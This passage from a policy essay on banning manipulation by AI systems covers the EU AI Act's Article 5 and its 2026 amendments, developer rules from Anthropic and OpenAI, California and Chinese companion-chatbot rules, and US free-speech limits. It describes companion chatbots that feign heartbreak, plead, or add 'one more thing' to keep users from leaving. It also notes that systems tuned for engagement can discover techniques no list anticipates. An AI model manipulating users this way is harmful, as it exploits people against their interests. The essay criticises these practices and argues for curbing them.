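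A small effect may also fall outside the ban even if it reaches many people. The Commission counts scale as relevant, but thinks the effect on each individual must also be material and significant. Sunstein's *Defining Manipulation* describes how Facebook changed the feeds of 689,003 users for a week in 2012 to see whether it could affect their emotions. Users who saw fewer negative posts wrote fewer negative posts. The experiment caused widespread alarm, but the average change was tiny, so Article 5 would probably not have forbidden it. American consumer law is better on this point, because the Federal Trade Commission can treat a small harm to many people as substantial.

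Other European laws cover some of the manipulation that the ban leaves out. Consumer law forbids misleading and aggressive commercial practices whether or not they cause significant harm, and the Digital Services Act forbids dark patterns on online platforms.

In July 2026 the EU amended Article 5 without changing its two bans on manipulation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added bans on AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and on systems that produce child sexual abuse material. Both apply from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). These bans concern the manipulation of images, not of people, but they show that legislators can write a ban that doesn't require proof that a particular image caused significant harm, because they judged the whole practice harmful. The maker of a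 general image tool is still liable only if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and it lacks reasonable safeguards.

It is too early to tell how well Article 5 works against manipulation. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* (2026), written before August of that year, reports no formal enforcement action over prohibited practices.

### Developers' rules and laws on companion chatbots

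AI developers have written stricter rules for their own models. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution describing how it wants its model Claude to behave. The constitution allows Claude to change people's minds only by legitimate means, such as evidence, good arguments, and appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant. Claude may not exploit psychological weaknesses, and businesses that build on it can't instruct it to manipulate users against their interests, for example with false urgency or threats.

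Anthropic does not include a ban on manipulation among the few "hard constraints" that Claude must never break, such as the one against helping to make weapons of mass destruction. It describes honesty as close to a hard constraint and rules out even white lies. In general it prefers judgment to rules, but it favours firm rules where mistakes would do serious harm, where a model's judgment may be unreliable, or where people would otherwise have a reason to keep pressing the model until it gave way. All three conditions plausibly hold for manipulation, which is an argument for making the ban a hard constraint.

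The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec forbid the model to steer users toward an agenda of its own, including by psychological manipulation. OpenAI also commits not to let anyone use its models for targeted or large-scale manipulation. The Model Spec's rule against lying is a default that explicit instructions can change, which allows fiction and bluffing games. The rule about agendas doesn't obviously cover a shop that wants the model to steer customers toward the shop's agenda, so other rules have to protect those customers.

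Governments have mostly regulated companion chatbots in ways other than banning manipulation. A California law in force since January 2026 requires operators to tell users that they are talking to an AI if they might otherwise be misled, to have a procedure for users who mention suicide, and to remind minors every three hours to take a break. An earlier version of the bill would have restricted rewards at unpredictable intervals, the technique that makes slot machines hard to leave, but legislators removed that restriction. China's internet regulator went further in draft rules published in December 2025. The draft forbade emotional manipulation and "emotional traps" that lead users into unreasonable decisions, and required companion services to let people leave when they ask to.

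| Rule | What it forbids | Does it build in weighing? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) and (b) | Manipulation or exploitation that is likely to cause significant harm | Yes, in judging the harm |
| AI Act, 2026 additions | Intimate images without consent, and child sexual abuse material | Only about a provider's safeguards |
| Anthropic's constitution | Manipulation by Claude | Very little |
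| OpenAI's Model Spec | Steering users toward the model's own agenda | Not for this, though the rule on lying is a default |
| Californian law | No general ban on manipulation | – |
| Chinese draft of 2025 | Emotional manipulation, and obstructing users who want to leave | Only in judging which decisions are unreasonable |

A developer can reasonably adopt a stricter rule than a legislature. If Anthropic's rule makes Claude a little too cautious, some users get a less effective pep talk, whereas a small company may face a ruinous fine for something harmless if a law is too strict.

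### How much should a ban cover?

The most obvious objection to a broad ban is that people disagree about what manipulation is. In *> 50 Shades*, a reply to Sunstein, the marketing researchers Alba and Zheng (2016) struggled to turn his ideas into practical policy because of such problems of definition. Sunstein himself warns that a legal right against manipulation could be too vague and too broad. If Cohen is right that manipulation has no sharp boundary, a better definition won't solve this problem.

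A ban can still work if some cases are clearly manipulation and others clearly aren't. A chatbot that claims to be heartbroken to stop a user from cancelling is manipulating her, and people can recognize this without a theory of manipulation. A developer can also tell its model to treat doubtful cases as forbidden, which does little harm as long as an honest reply would work nearly as well. A court can't do the same, because companies are entitled to know in advance what they can be punished for.

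A ban can also do harm by being too broad. Suppose it covers all influence that isn't rational persuasion, including gentle words chosen for their effect on someone's mood. If this takes away a comfort worth one unit in 100,000 of the million conversations, the loss is 100,000 units, about twice the 49,950 units of harm that the system would have done by manipulating people wrongly. Forbidding tact may therefore make a ban worse than no ban. The ban should forbid deception, invented urgency, feigned suffering and the use of someone's insecurities against them, but allow the system to remind Tonya before an interview how well she has prepared.

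The ban also has to allow some trickery in activities where people have accepted it. A chess program may set traps, a negotiating agent may bluff about its limit, and a phone company's decoy may waste a scammer's time. These exceptions are safer than one for emergencies because they depend on the system's purpose, which the developer can decide beforehand and outsiders can check without knowing what anyone was thinking.

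Sunstein's advice to begin with particular practices suggests a list of forbidden techniques, which is clear and easy to enforce. If a rule requires a companion to end the conversation when the user says goodbye, for example, a tester can check compliance in an afternoon without a theory of manipulation. But a list covers only the techniques its drafters thought of. A legislator who read the apps' replies to users saying goodbye would probably forbid pleading and pretending to grab the user's arm. She might well overlook "one more thing", which seems innocent and kept people longest. A system that learns by trial and error what keeps users talking will tend to find techniques the list leaves out.

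European consumer law combines a blacklist of practices that are unfair in all circumstances, such as falsely claiming that an offer is about to end, with a general standard that authorities apply case by case to everything else. The same combination would suit AI systems. Regulators could ban listed techniques whether or not they cause harm, and keep a harm condition like the AI Act's for unlisted ones.

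### Free speech

In the United States, a broad legal ban would also conflict with the First Amendment. In 1988 the Supreme Court protected a magazine's crude parody of the preacher Jerry Falwell. Sunstein thinks the parody could be seen as a form of manipulation because it was designed to make readers unable to take Falwell seriously again. In 2012 the Court declined to exclude false statements in general from protection. If even some lies are protected, a law against manipulation that involves no falsehood would be very hard to defend in politics. Sunstein thinks the government has more room to regulate advertising but still considers the obstacles formidable.

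It isn't clear how far this protects chatbots. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida heard a case about a teenager who had killed himself after long conversations with a companion chatbot. The judge declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. One can also argue that designing an app to obstruct people who want to leave is conduct rather than speech. That argument is stronger for a cancel button hidden behind six screens than for a chatbot's plea for the user to stay.

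European lawmakers admit in the 2026 regulation that their new bans interfere with freedom of expression, but defend them partly on the grounds that they are "closely tailored". A ban on listed techniques in commercial products could meet that standard more easily than a general ban on manipulation.

A developer can still adopt a broad ban on manipulation for its own model. A rule against guilt-tripping people, for example, would limit only that developer's product, and users who want a manipulative chatbot could look for one elsewhere.

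### Keeping the rule when breaking it would be better

Some conversations will still go worse because of the ban. Suppose Tonya tells her companion that she is going back to her violent partner, and a lie like Irving's about his sister would have stopped her. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart called it "rule worship" to follow a rule because it usually does good, even when you can see that breaking it would do more good. Irving would be guilty of rule worship if he told the truth only because honesty is normally best.

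Smart's charge of rule worship is weaker against a developer, which chooses one rule for Tonya and everyone else who types something similar, including people who are joking, writing a novel or describing a partner who has done nothing wrong. If a ban works better than case-by-case judgment across all these conversations, choosing it isn't rule worship. The AI system talking to Tonya is in a similar position if it can't distinguish her from the others reliably enough. If it could, the charge would apply to it as much as to Irving.

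When doctors found that Sunstein's father had an untreatable brain tumour and about a year to live, Sunstein's mother told her husband that the tests had found nothing serious. Sunstein says he doesn't know whether she was wrong. She had at least been married to him and could judge what he would have wanted. A hospital chatbot that told the same lie to every patient with such a tumour would deceive some who wanted to make a will or see an estranged son. A chatbot can avoid both the lie and a brutal announcement by telling the patient that his doctor will go through the results with him.

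A ban on manipulation leaves some people worse off. A developer that adopts one owes it to them to make the honest alternatives as good as it can, because its AI can offer them nothing else. Tonya's companion can tell her plainly that it is afraid for her, remind her of what she said on the day she left, and offer to connect her to a domestic violence helpline, where the person who answers isn't bound by the ban and can hear whether she is crying.
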